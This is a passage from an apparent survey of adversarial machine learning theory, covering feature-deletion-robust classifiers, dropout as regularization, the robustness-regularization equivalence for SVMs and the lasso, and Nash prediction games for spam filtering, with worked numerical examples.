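A further theorem covers corruption, in which the adversary chooses N features and random noise replaces their values. The noise lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero, so its effects partly cancel out. If the surviving features provide a margin of at least B√(2N ln(1/ε)), the noise causes an error with a probability of at most ε. For N = 50 and ε = 1%, the required margin is about 21B. An adversary who also chose the values could shift the score by 50B, so the theorem does not protect against a spammer who inserts well-chosen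 words.

Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, later handled features corrupted to arbitrary values by training several classifiers on separate groups of features and taking a majority vote. With 900 features in nine groups, an adversary that changes four features can affect at most four votes, so the majority is right if the other five classifiers are. In recognizing italic letters, 25 such classifiers had an error of about 6%, and at most 10% on the same test data with five features of each letter corrupted. The drawback is that each classifier uses only a fraction of the features.

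### An online version, and tests against an adversary

The linear program is computationally demanding, and running it on MNIST required a server with 16 gigabytes of memory. Dekel and Shamir therefore also adapted the Perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that processes one example at a time. Their version first finds the most damaging deletion under the current weights. If the example then has a positive loss, the algorithm adds a small multiple of yxⱼ to the weight of each remaining feature and cuts any weight that exceeds B back to the limit. The final classifier uses the average of all the weight vectors from training. If the absolute feature values in each example add up to at most 1, the average loss during training exceeds that of the best fixed classifier within the same limits by at most B√(2(d + 1)/n).

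Dekel and Shamir first repeated Globerson and Roweis's random deletion tests on SpamBase and the digits 4 and 7. With 50 training examples, their linear program had clearly lower error than the published FDROP results. They then tested both their algorithms against a simulated adversary that knew the classifier's weights and deleted the most useful features of each test example. Both algorithms did much better than an SVM.

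The extended study added FDROP to this harder test and used four data sets: breast cancer, SpamBase, and all 45 pairs of digits from each of two image collections. The new methods beat the SVM in every case except breast cancer with corrupted features, where all methods did equally well. They were no better than FDROP on breast cancer and spam, but clearly better on both sets of digits. Dekel and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater redundancy of images. The linear program was more accurate when features were deleted, while the Perceptron version was more accurate when they were corrupted.

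The digit results depend on the value assigned to each pixel. When every pixel had the value 1, even a small budget let the adversary "completely devastate" all the classifiers on MNIST. The experiments therefore based each pixel's value on how much it reveals about the label, so deleting the most informative pixels used the most budget. This can be realistic for a machine, since an engineer could install more reliable sensors for the important pixels, but an opponent has no reason to observe such limits. The choice may also have favored the new methods over FDROP, which assumes that every deletion uses the same amount of budget.

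Dekel and colleagues expected that if a spammer spoiled one feature after another, engineers would eventually need new features and a new classifier, even if the original filter was robust. A dense classifier gives them more time to develop the replacement.

### Averaging over deletions instead

If features fail at random, the learner can minimize the average loss over all possible failures. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues introduced such a method in *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (2013) and described it again in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014). It has the same effect as training on infinitely many randomly corrupted copies of each example, but computes the average loss with a formula.

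Suppose each feature disappears independently with probability q, and the learner divides the surviving values by 1 − q so that the average score stays the same. For the squared loss, the average is

(w·x − y)² + [q/(1 − q)] Σⱼ (wⱼxⱼ)².

The second term is the variance of the score. With q = 1/2, it is 4 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 4.52 for contributions of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4, but only 3 for contributions of 1, 1 and 1. Averaging therefore also favors an even spread, without searching for the worst deletion. The exponential loss also has an exact formula, a product with one factor per feature. For the logistic loss, van der Maaten and colleagues minimize an upper bound, and each step takes about ten times as long as in ordinary training.

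They criticized worst-case methods as slow, inflexible and focused on events that rarely happen. Their main comparison used all 60,000 MNIST training images and deleted pixels from the test images at random. The averaged logistic loss had lower error than FDROP at every level of deletion. With half the pixels missing, averaging reduced the error of ordinary logistic regression by 60%. However, the averaging method assumes random deletion, and they tuned q on images with the same proportion of missing pixels. The test supports using averaging when sensors are unreliable, but it did not include an adversary choosing which pixels to delete.

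Averaging also helped when no features were missing at test time. On Amazon product reviews, it reduced errors by up to 22%, and the best results came from deleting 80% to 90% of the words during training. The ordinary penalty on the weights often became unnecessary.

The method is closely related to dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 for neural networks. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. When applied to the inputs of a linear model, it samples the deletions that van der Maaten and colleagues average over. Wager, Wang and Liang, in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013), showed that for models such as logistic regression, dropout is approximately a penalty on the squared weights after rescaling the features. The penalty favors rare but useful features. The formula for the squared loss suggests that this is because a word adds to the penalty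 only in messages that contain it. *To Drop or Not to Drop* (2015) reports the same general conclusion from several studies of convex problems.

A model can also combine averaging with worst-case reasoning by letting an adversary choose the probability distribution of the noise instead of the individual changes. In 2012, Livni, Crammer and Globerson studied an adversary of this kind, limited only by the variance of the noise. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) argues that dropout is optimal against this kind of adversary for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

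## Robust optimization and regularization shown to be equivalent, 2009

FDROP and the robust support vector machines before it add worst-case protection to a classifier that already has a regularizer. Xu and colleagues proved in 2009 that the regularizer is itself a form of worst-case protection. When no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, minimizing the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights gives the same classifier as minimizing the worst-case hinge loss with no penalty, provided that the disturbances to all examples share a single budget. Bertsimas and Fertis independently found the same result for linear classifiers in 2008.

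### One budget for all examples

Suppose the adversary replaces each training example xᵢ by xᵢ + δᵢ. Xu and colleagues limit the total size of the disturbances instead of the size of each one:

‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c.

The adversary can use the whole budget c on one example or divide it among several. If each of the n examples had its own limit instead, that limit would have to be c to allow all the same disturbances, and the total disturbance could then reach nc.

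The general definition starts with an "atomic uncertainty set" N₀, which contains the disturbances possible for an example that receives the whole budget. N₀ must include zero, and the largest value of w·δ over N₀ must be finite and the same for w and −w. Balls and ellipsoids centered at zero qualify, but a lopsided set does not. A "sublinear aggregated uncertainty set" is then any set of joint disturbances that meets two conditions:

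- It includes every case in which one example receives a disturbance from N₀ and the others stay as they are.
- In every case it includes, example i receives αᵢ times a disturbance from N₀, where the αᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1.

The limit on the total satisfies both conditions, with a ball of radius c as N₀. So does a rule that lets the adversary move only one example, by up to c. The limit Σᵢ √(c‖δᵢ‖) ≤ c also satisfies them. It discourages spreading changes across examples, because an adversary that moves two examples equally can move each by only c/4. The theorem gives the same penalty for all three constraints.

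### The theorem and its proof

Let mᵢ be the margin of example i, and let N₀ be the ball of radius c, so that the whole budget can lower one margin by cD(w), where D(w) is the dual norm of the weights. If the training data are not separable, then for every w and b

worst-case total hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + cD(w).

For other choices of N₀, the largest value of w·δ over N₀ replaces cD(w). The learner may add any other regularizer to both sides.

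The proof bounds the left side above and below by the right side. Lowering a margin by some amount raises the hinge loss by at most that amount. If example i receives the fraction αᵢ of the budget, its loss therefore rises by at most αᵢcD(w). The fractions add up to 1, so the total loss rises by at most cD(w).

The other direction requires the examples to be non-separable, so that whatever w and b the learner chooses, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary or exactly on it. That example's hinge loss is already positive, so reducing its margin further raises the loss by the same amount. An adversary that uses its whole budget on this example therefore raises the total loss by exactly cD(w).

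With a Euclidean budget, the penalty is c times the length of w, whereas the usual SVM penalizes half the squared length. Each version gives the same solutions as the other when its coefficient is chosen suitably.

Suppose three examples have margins 2, 0.5 and −0.2, and the adversary has a shared budget that can lower the margins by a total of 1. The ordinary hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.2, or 1.7 in total. If the adversary uses the budget on the second or third example, or divides it between them, the total rises to 2.7. Using it all on the first example doesn't change the loss, because that margin only falls to 1. If each example has its own budget of 1, the margins become 1, −0.5 and −1.2, and the total loss is 0 + 1.5 + 2.2 = 3.7.

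| Margins | Ordinary loss | Loss with a shared budget | Loss with separate budgets | Ordinary loss plus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 0.5, −0.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows how the equivalence fails on separable data. The adversary can lower one margin from 3 to 2, which causes no loss, but the penalty formula still adds 1.

For given weights, the proof requires only that at least one example have a margin of 1 or less. If the data are separable, the learner can raise every margin above 1, so this condition can fail. If some boundary is farther than c from every example, the learner can scale up the weights until the shared-budget loss is zero. Infinitely many classifiers are then equally good solutions to the min-max problem, while the penalty still favors small weights in the penalized problem.

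This exception matters in practice because data with far more features than examples, such as the competition emails used to test FDROP, are almost always separable.

### What the worst case looks like

The shared-budget adversary is an odd model of a spammer. It can maximize the hinge loss by using its whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, such as a spam message that already reaches the inbox. A spammer would gain nothing by disguising that message further, but the adversary does because the hinge loss keeps rising as a misclassified example moves further from the decision boundary.

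The equivalence extends to separable data if the adversary may also move a fraction of an example. With the three examples that have margins of 3, the adversary could move 1% of one example 100 times as far as the budget would allow for the whole example. The margin of that 1% falls from 3 to −97, which gives a loss of 98. Weighted at 1%, this loss adds 0.98 to the total. As the fraction shrinks and the distance grows in proportion, the total approaches 1, the value of the penalty.

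Moving fractions of examples amounts to changing the training data's probability distribution while limiting the average distance that probability moves, called the Wasserstein distance. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) derives norm penalties from such limits for several standard losses. For linear regression, it also constructs worst-case distributions in which a tiny share of one example moves very far. The result is more general than the 2009 theorem, but its worst case looks even less like real noise or a real attack.

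### Choosing the budget

Practitioners usually choose regularization coefficients by trial and error on held-out data. The theorem gives the coefficients a physical interpretation as the total size of the disturbance, and Xu and colleagues propose choosing them on that basis.

One proposal uses a chance constraint for random disturbances with a known distribution. The learner tries to minimize the level that the total hinge loss exceeds only, say, 5% of the time. This problem is generally intractable, but a simple approximation is to simulate the disturbances, find the total size c that they exceed 5% of the time, and train an ordinary classifier with the penalty cD(w). With at least 95% probability, the loss on the disturbed data is then no larger than the penalized training loss.

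Earlier methods applied a chance constraint to each example separately, which requires far more protection than a shared budget when the disturbances are independent. If the disturbances to 100 examples have independent, exponentially distributed sizes with mean 0.1, their total exceeds 11.7 only 5% of the time. Each disturbance exceeds 0.3 with the same probability, so separate budgets would add up to 30. If all the disturbances instead had the same random size, their total would exceed 30 in 5% of cases, and the shared budget would also have to be 30.

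If the learner has a probability distribution for c, only the mean matters, because the penalty is proportional to c. Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction and size of the differences would indicate which norm to penalize and how strongly. They interpret the common practice of rescaling features to similar variances as a correction for noise that is larger in some directions than in others. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show whether these methods choose better coefficients than validation on held-out data does.

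The theorem offers an explanation for Trafalis and Gilbert's finding that an ordinary regularized SVM often does better than a robust one with separate budgets when the noise is not adversarial. It shows that the ordinary SVM is also robust, but against a smaller and more plausible total disturbance.

### Kernels and the 2013 counterexample

An SVM with a kernel k represents each input x by features Φ(x), where k(x, x′) is the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The theorem still holds if the adversary disturbs Φ(x) instead of x and no classifier that is linear in the features separates the training data. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), a separating classifier always exists, so the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

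A real opponent changes the input, not its features. To connect the two, Xu and colleagues use the distance between the features of two inputs, whose square is

k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between the feature vectors of x and x′ is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). With γ = 1, moving an input by 0.5 moves its features by about 0.67, so a classifier that withstands every feature disturbance of size 0.67 also withstands every input change of size 0.5. For most common kernels, small input changes cause small feature changes, so withstanding feature disturbances also gives some protection against input changes.

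An appendix to the paper also stated that, for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs and decrease with it, the worst case over a ball of inputs equals the worst case over the corresponding ball in the feature space. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) disproved this with a short counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*.

They use the Gaussian kernel and take w = Φ(x), so the score of x is k(x, x) = 1. No other input scores higher, because the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1. But a feature disturbance of size 0.67 can raise the score to as much as 1.67, when it points in the direction of w. The faulty proof assumed that the features of real inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in the feature space, but they all have length 1, so none comes close to a point of length 1.67.

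The worst case over inputs is still never worse than the one over features, so half of the theorem holds. As Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out, the appendix theorem is not used elsewhere in the paper, so the main equivalence and the other results stand. But the counterexample affects how to read the kernel version, because a kernel SVM also guards against feature disturbances that no change of the input could produce. It may therefore be more cautious than any real opponent requires.

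### Robustness as an explanation for generalization

Xu and colleagues then used robustness to prove that SVMs are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows. Here the training and test data come from the same distribution and nobody tampers with either. The proof treats the test examples as disturbed copies of the training examples:

1. Divide the space of inputs into small cells with diagonal c.
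2. Pair each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies in the same cell, using each training example only once.
3. The two members of a pair are at most c apart, so the test example's hinge loss is at most c‖w‖ larger than its partner's.
4. Count every test example without a partner as an error.

This gives

test error ≤ share of unpaired examples + c‖w‖ + average training hinge loss.

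With more data, the training and test counts in each cell become proportionally closer, and the unpaired share goes to zero. The learner can then let c shrink slowly. If the kernel is also flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, the remaining steps of a 2005 proof by Steinwart establish consistency.

The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the published abstract's claim of "establishing robustness as the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". Steinwart had already proved consistency using measures of complexity and stability, so the new argument adds a second explanation without ruling out the first. The proof also does not use the exact equivalence. Every test example may be up to c away from its partner, which corresponds to separate budgets, and the proof needs only the upper bound, which also holds for separable data.

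The proof also guarantees little for training sets of realistic size. With ten features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, there are more than 100 million cells for each label, and the paper's bound can rule out an unpaired share of 10% only with more than 100 billion training examples. Xu and colleagues stress that their error bound does not depend on how rich the set of possible classifiers is, but it does depend on the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

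A penalty on the norm is useful only if similar inputs have similar features. The paper's best evidence for this is a kernel k(x, x′) that is 1 if the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can fit the training data perfectly, but it assigns every new input to the same class, so its test error stays at 50% with balanced classes. The norm penalty protects against small disturbances in the feature space, but any two different inputs are √2 apart there, so it doesn't protect against small changes to a training input.

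However, complexity theory also explains this failure. To fit n distinct examples with this kernel, the weight vector needs a length of about √n. The usual complexity bounds are proportional to that length divided by √n, so they stay roughly constant as n grows and also give no useful guarantee.

### The lasso and structured prediction

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved a parallel result for regression. The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and it is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero. In the robust version, each feature has its own budget. If column j of the data matrix X contains the values of feature j for all observations, the adversary can add an error of length up to cⱼ to that column. The worst-case residual is then

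‖Xw − y‖ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

An error in column j changes the residual by wⱼ times that error, and in the worst case all the changes point in the direction of the existing residual. For example, if the residual has length 2, the weights are 3 and −1, and the error in each column has length at most 0.1, the worst-case residual has length 2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4. With a single limit of 0.1 on the errors in the whole matrix, as in El Ghaoui and Lebret's work, the worst-case length is 2 + 0.1√10, or about 2.32.

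The lasso result does not need an assumption like non-separability. The hinge loss is flat for margins above 1, so an adversary can use some of its budget there without increasing the loss. In regression, it can always increase the norm of the residual, even if the original fit is perfect. The lasso normally uses the squared norm, which again changes only the coefficient of the penalty.

Robustness also explains why the lasso sets some weights to zero, because a feature receives a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every allowed disturbance. But the paper also proves that an algorithm that favors such sparse solutions cannot be stable, where stable means that its solution changes little when one training example is removed. The lasso can therefore be sensitive to the choice of training examples, even though it is robust to bounded measurement errors.

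The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) covers the lasso and SVM equivalences alongside the earlier work on least squares, and the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the lasso result as a standard theorem.

*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extended the approach to structured prediction, where the output is an object such as a sequence of labels instead of a single class. If the feature disturbances lie in an ellipsoid, the robust problem is equivalent to the ordinary one with an added dual-norm penalty. If linear constraints define the set of disturbances, the penalty is linear after a transformation of the weights. The method did better than ordinary structural SVMs on real data whose distribution drifted between training and testing.

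### Exact results for regression with separate budgets

Adversarial training of neural networks gives each example its own budget, and recent theory has studied the same setup in simpler models. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, analyzed linear regression with the squared loss when the adversary can move every input by up to r. If e = y − w·x is the ordinary error, the worst-case loss of an example is

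(|e| + rD(w))² = e² + 2r|e|D(w) + r²D(w)².

The penalty is now inside the square, so large weights add more to the loss when the errors are large. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) finds a similar form for powers of the hinge loss when there is a limit on how far the data distribution can move.

To see the difference, consider one training example with y = 1 and x of length 1, and let w = ax. The worst-case loss is then (|1 − a| + r|a|)², which is smallest at a = 1, a perfect fit, when r is below 1 and at a = 0 when r is above 1. Ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of w to the squared error, gives a = 1/(1 + λ), so the weight shrinks gradually as λ increases.

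Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version of this jump. When there are more features than examples and the data allow a perfect fit, adversarial training with any r up to a threshold selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. The threshold can be computed from the training data. Ridge regression reaches the corresponding solution only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

Outside this range, adversarial training can closely resemble the older methods. If the limit applies to each coordinate, D(w) is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso. On data from 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training and the lasso produced almost the same sequence of solutions as the penalty increased. The two methods coincide exactly under some conditions, including positive outputs, centered features and sufficiently small weights.

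In theory, the lasso penalty should be proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. Adversarial training has the advantage that a suitable r does not depend on the noise level, probably because the middle term of the expanded loss grows with the errors.

Ribeiro and colleagues also extend the worst-case formula to all convex losses that meet a mild continuity condition, and they describe their classification result as a generalization of the 2009 theorem. However, their result limits the change to each example separately and does not require non-separable data, so it generalizes the older formula for bounded changes rather than the 2009 theorem, in which all examples share one budget.

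*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) studies kernel regression when an adversary can disturb the features by up to r. The worst-case loss is (|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of the fitted function in the feature space. Solving a series of weighted kernel ridge regressions minimizes this loss, whereas the worst case over disturbances to the inputs is usually intractable.

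The method relies on the half of the 2009 appendix theorem that survived, that protecting the features also protects the inputs. With the Gaussian kernel, a feature budget of r covers input changes of up to √(log(2/(2 − r²))/γ), or about 0.07 for r = 0.1 and γ = 1. (The paper's table has r in place of r², which would give 0.23 and overstate the protection.)

Their error bounds again do not require the learner to know the noise level. If σ is the size of the noise, R the norm of the true function and n the number of examples, the bound is proportional to σR/√n when the budget is proportional to 1/√n. Kernel ridge regression achieves this only if the learner sets its penalty using the ratio of σ to R. The proofs use Gaussian complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random noise, so complexity remains useful for explaining generalization even when a learner is trained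 against an adversary.

In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used Abalone, a standard data set for predicting the age of shellfish. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean change up to 0.1 | Change of up to 0.1 per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
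| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature disturbances, default budget | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature disturbances, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input disturbances, limited per feature | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default budget improved robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. The larger budget gave the best result under the strongest attack, but lowered R² on unattacked data from 0.57 to 0.38. Training against input changes, which the attacks also used, helped very little. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimize, so the difference may reflect the difficulty of the search more than which disturbances a learner should guard against.

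Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied the course of training itself. In this analysis, the learner uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each new random example, and the inputs have many normally distributed features. For linear regression with a Euclidean budget r, if the errors are normal with standard deviation s, the average worst-case loss is about

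s² + 1.6rs‖w‖ + r²‖w‖².

Because of the middle term, the effective strength of the penalty depends on the ratio of ‖w‖ to s, which changes during training. Sabelli proves that the loss evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both adapt during training. If the ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression with the final penalty strength. Training is also less predictable than in ordinary least squares. Without noise in the outputs, some constant learning rates bring the weights in ordinary least squares steadily closer to the best solution, but no constant rate guarantees this in the adversarial version.

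## Nash prediction games and the conditions for one equilibrium, 2009 to 2012

A norm penalty protects against an adversary that only wants to raise the learner's loss. Dalvi and colleagues had given the spammer its own aims and costs, but they could not compute equilibria in general because there were too many possible classifiers. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) made the problem manageable by restricting the learner to choosing the weights of a linear classifier and the adversary to shifting each training message in feature space. Both choices are continuous, so calculus can replace the search through a list of strategies.

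The 2009 paper included a theorem on when a Nash prediction game has exactly one equilibrium. The theorem was wrong, and in 2012 Brückner and colleagues replaced it with one that also requires sufficiently strong regularization.

### Two cost functions

The adversary in this game is the data generator. In his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) justifies merging all senders into this one player by noting that they do not compete with each other, since honest and dishonest senders alike want their mail delivered.

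Let xᵢ be a training message, yᵢ its label (+1 for spam) and zᵢ the version of the message after the data generator has altered it. In Nash logistic regression, the simplest version of the game, the learner chooses w to minimize

Σᵢ aᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·zᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

and the data generator chooses all the zᵢ to minimize

Σᵢ gᵢ log(1 + exp(w·zᵢ)) + (ρ/2n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The learner's loss is the logistic loss, which is similar to the hinge loss but smooth. The data generator's loss increases with the score of every message, spam or not, because the filter blocks messages with high scores. The last term is the transformation cost, and a larger ρ penalizes changes more heavily. The positive weights aᵢ and gᵢ set how much each message matters to each player, and each set of weights sums to 1. For instance, an email provider might give important legitimate messages a large aᵢ.

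The players' interests only partly conflict. A spam message with a score of 2 gives the learner a loss of 0.13 and the data generator a loss of 2.13. Their interests align on legitimate mail, where a message with a score of −2 gives each of them a loss of 0.13.

In a Nash prediction game, both players move at the same time. Brückner gives the example of a filter for outgoing mail. If a spammer misjudges the filter, the provider blocks the account, and if the provider misjudges the spam, other providers may block its server. Neither side has much time to react to the other. Brückner treats the longer contest as a series of separate games, since spammers typically rent networks of hijacked computers for one campaign at a time and want each one to make a profit.

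### What goes wrong with several equilibria

Advice to play a Nash equilibrium is useful only if both players have the same one in mind. For a single spam message with one feature, whose value is 4.4, and with λ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the game has three equilibria. The table lists them and then two cases in which the players aim at different ones.

| Learner's weight w | Altered feature z | Learner's cost | Spammer's cost |
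| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.28 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 10.2 |
| 3.80 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 9.6 |
| 1.97 | 2.45 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| 1.97 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 9.6 |
| 5.28 | 2.45 | 0.14 | 14.8 |

In each equilibrium, the learner's weight and the spammer's response reinforce each other. A large weight makes it worthwhile for the spammer to remove most of the feature, and the learner then needs a large weight to detect what remains. With a small weight, the spammer leaves more of the feature in place, so a small weight is enough. Both players would prefer the equilibrium with w = 1.97. But if the learner chooses this weight while the spammer expects 5.28, the learner's cost is 0.50, higher than in any equilibrium. If the learner chooses 5.28 while the spammer expects 1.97, the spammer's cost rises to 14.8.

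Brückner and colleagues consider equilibrium play rational only if there is exactly one equilibrium and the players move simultaneously, know both cost functions and minimize their own costs. In the 2009 paper, they also warn that an adversary willing to accept higher costs to hurt the learner can make the equilibrium classifier more costly than the cautious min-max choice.

### Rosen's condition for a single equilibrium

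Proving that an equilibrium exists is easier than proving that there is only one. The earlier deletion game had no equilibrium in fixed choices because the learner had to rely entirely on one feature or the other, whereas here it can rely on each feature to any degree. Each player's cost function is continuous and is convex in that player's own choice. If the allowed choices also form closed, bounded and convex sets, a standard theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium without randomization.

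For uniqueness, both papers use a condition that J. Ben Rosen published in 1965. For any pair of choices u, let g(u) be a list of slopes that shows how fast each player's cost changes with that player's own choice. One may multiply each player's slopes by a positive constant. Rosen's condition is that

(g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) > 0

for any two different pairs of choices u and v.

This condition rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose u and v are two different equilibria. At u, no player can reduce its cost by moving toward its choice in v, so g(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0. For the same reason, g(v)·(u − v) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition.

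In practice, one checks Rosen's condition using the derivative of g, a matrix J called the pseudo-Jacobian. The condition holds if J is positive definite for every pair of choices, meaning that vᵀJv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. J is generally not symmetric because its rows come from different players' cost functions.

### The flaw in the 2009 proof

The 2009 theorem required convex, twice-differentiable losses, one increasing and the other decreasing in the score. It also required strictly convex regularizers, but these could be arbitrarily weak. The example with three equilibria meets these requirements if w and z can range from −10 to 10, so the theorem is false.

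Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the error in the proof in 2010, according to a preprint by Brückner and colleagues. The proof split J into two matrices, showed that their eigenvalues were positive, and concluded that J was positive definite. That reasoning works for symmetric matrices but not for others. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, but v = (1, −1) gives vᵀAv = −2. A sum of two matrices with positive eigenvalues can also have a negative eigenvalue. The matrix B with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) also has only the eigenvalue 1, but A + B has eigenvalues 6 and −2.

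Kanzow then worked with Brückner and Scheffer on the corrected version.

### The proof of 2012

The new proof first treats the data generator as n separate players, one for each message. This does not change the equilibria, but it allows a different constant, aᵢ/gᵢ, for each message's slopes. The proof then splits J into three parts and uses vᵀJv instead of the eigenvalues of non-symmetric matrices.

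The argument is short for Nash logistic regression when all messages have the same weight, 1/n. Let v₀ be the part of v that belongs to the learner's weights and vᵢ the part that belongs to message i. The first part of vᵀJv contains the curvature of the losses:

(1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ (v₀·zᵢ + w·vᵢ)²,

where cᵢ ≥ 0 is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. This can never be negative. However, the terms combine into a square only if both players' losses have the same curvature. The two logistic losses do, since log(1 + exp(s)) = s + log(1 + exp(−s)), so they differ only by a straight line.

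The second part sets the penalties against the slopes of the losses:

(1/n) Σᵢ [λ‖v₀‖² + ρ‖vᵢ‖² + kᵢ v₀·vᵢ],

where kᵢ is the slope of the learner's loss plus the slope of the data generator's loss. The first two terms in the brackets add up to at least 2√(λρ)‖v₀‖‖vᵢ‖, while the last can subtract at most |kᵢ|‖v₀‖‖vᵢ‖. Both slopes lie strictly between −1 and 1, so |kᵢ| is always less than 2. The sum is therefore positive for every nonzero v if

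λρ ≥ 1.

The third part is the regularizers' curvature above its minimum. It is never negative, and it is zero when the regularizers are squared lengths. J is therefore positive definite under this condition, and the equilibrium is unique.

The example with three equilibria has λρ = 0.01, far below the bound. Under the bound, a learner must regularize more strongly if the data generator can change messages easily. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, because training data are then a poor guide to future mail. The bound is so high because of legitimate mail. On spam, the two slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel, so |kᵢ| is less than 1. If the data generator could alter only spam, λρ ≥ 1/4 would be enough.

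With unequal weights, the condition becomes λρ ≥ n Σᵢ aᵢgᵢ. If both players spread almost all their weight evenly over the same 40 of 400 messages, λρ must be at least about 10. The general theorem also allows other losses and regularizers, but if the two players' weights differ, the penalty for altering one message must not depend on how the data generator alters the others.

Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a "crucial restriction", since the equilibrium may not be unique if the cost functions differ arbitrarily. The requirement of convex sets also fits email poorly. A word is either present or absent, but the model has to allow fractions of a word, which gives the data generator more options than a real spammer has. Brückner and colleagues expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than necessary, but less defensive than one built for the worst case.

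### The Nash support vector machine

The hinge loss doesn't qualify for the theorem because it has a kink at a margin of 1. The Nash support vector machine replaces it with a smooth "trigonometric loss". For a margin m and a smoothing width s, this loss is

- −m if m is below −s,
- (s − m)/2 − (s/π) cos(πm/2s) if m is between −s and s,
- 0 if m is above s.

With s = 1, margins of −2, 0 and 1 give losses of 2, 0.18 and 0. The data generator's loss is the same function with every message's label set to −1. When all weights are equal, a unique equilibrium requires λρ > 1.

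In the Nash SVM, as in an ordinary SVM, messages with a large enough margin don't affect the weights, whereas every message has some effect in Nash logistic regression. Both methods also work with kernels if the altered messages are combinations of the training messages in feature space. A spammer would still have to find a real email with the desired features, which can be hard.

### Two ways to find the equilibrium

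One solver uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up how much each player could reduce its loss by changing only its own choice. The largest possible total is zero at an equilibrium, where neither player can improve alone, and positive everywhere else. In each round, the solver computes both players' best replies to the current choices and moves part of the way toward them, with a step size that reduces this total. It needs only a few rounds, but each requires solving several optimization problems.

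The other solver, extragradient descent, uses only slopes. Following the slopes directly can lead away from an equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses p to minimize pq, while the other chooses q to maximize it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). From (1, 0), a step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), which is farther away. The extragradient method uses this only as a trial point. It calculates the slopes there and applies them to the starting point, which gives (0.99, 0.1), slightly closer to the equilibrium than (1, 0). Each round takes little computation, but the method often took several thousand rounds on the email data. Brückner and colleagues could not tell which solver was faster overall.

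### First tests, 2009

The 2009 experiments used a public collection of 65,000 emails and a private one of 40,000, both in order of arrival. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on random samples of 200 messages from the oldest 6,000 and tested them on later mail. The Nash filter clearly beat an ordinary SVM and logistic regression on both collections. It also outperformed the worst-case SVM of Teo and colleagues, a result Brückner and Scheffer attribute to its regularizer.

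They compared it with another game in which the players' losses are exact opposites but each player still has its own regularizer. The game is not strictly zero-sum, but a player's best reply does not depend on the opponent's regularizer, so subtracting the data generator's transformation cost from the learner's cost does not change any equilibrium. If the game has a unique equilibrium, solving a min-max problem therefore finds it. This simpler filter was slightly better than the Nash filter on the public emails and not significantly different on the private ones.

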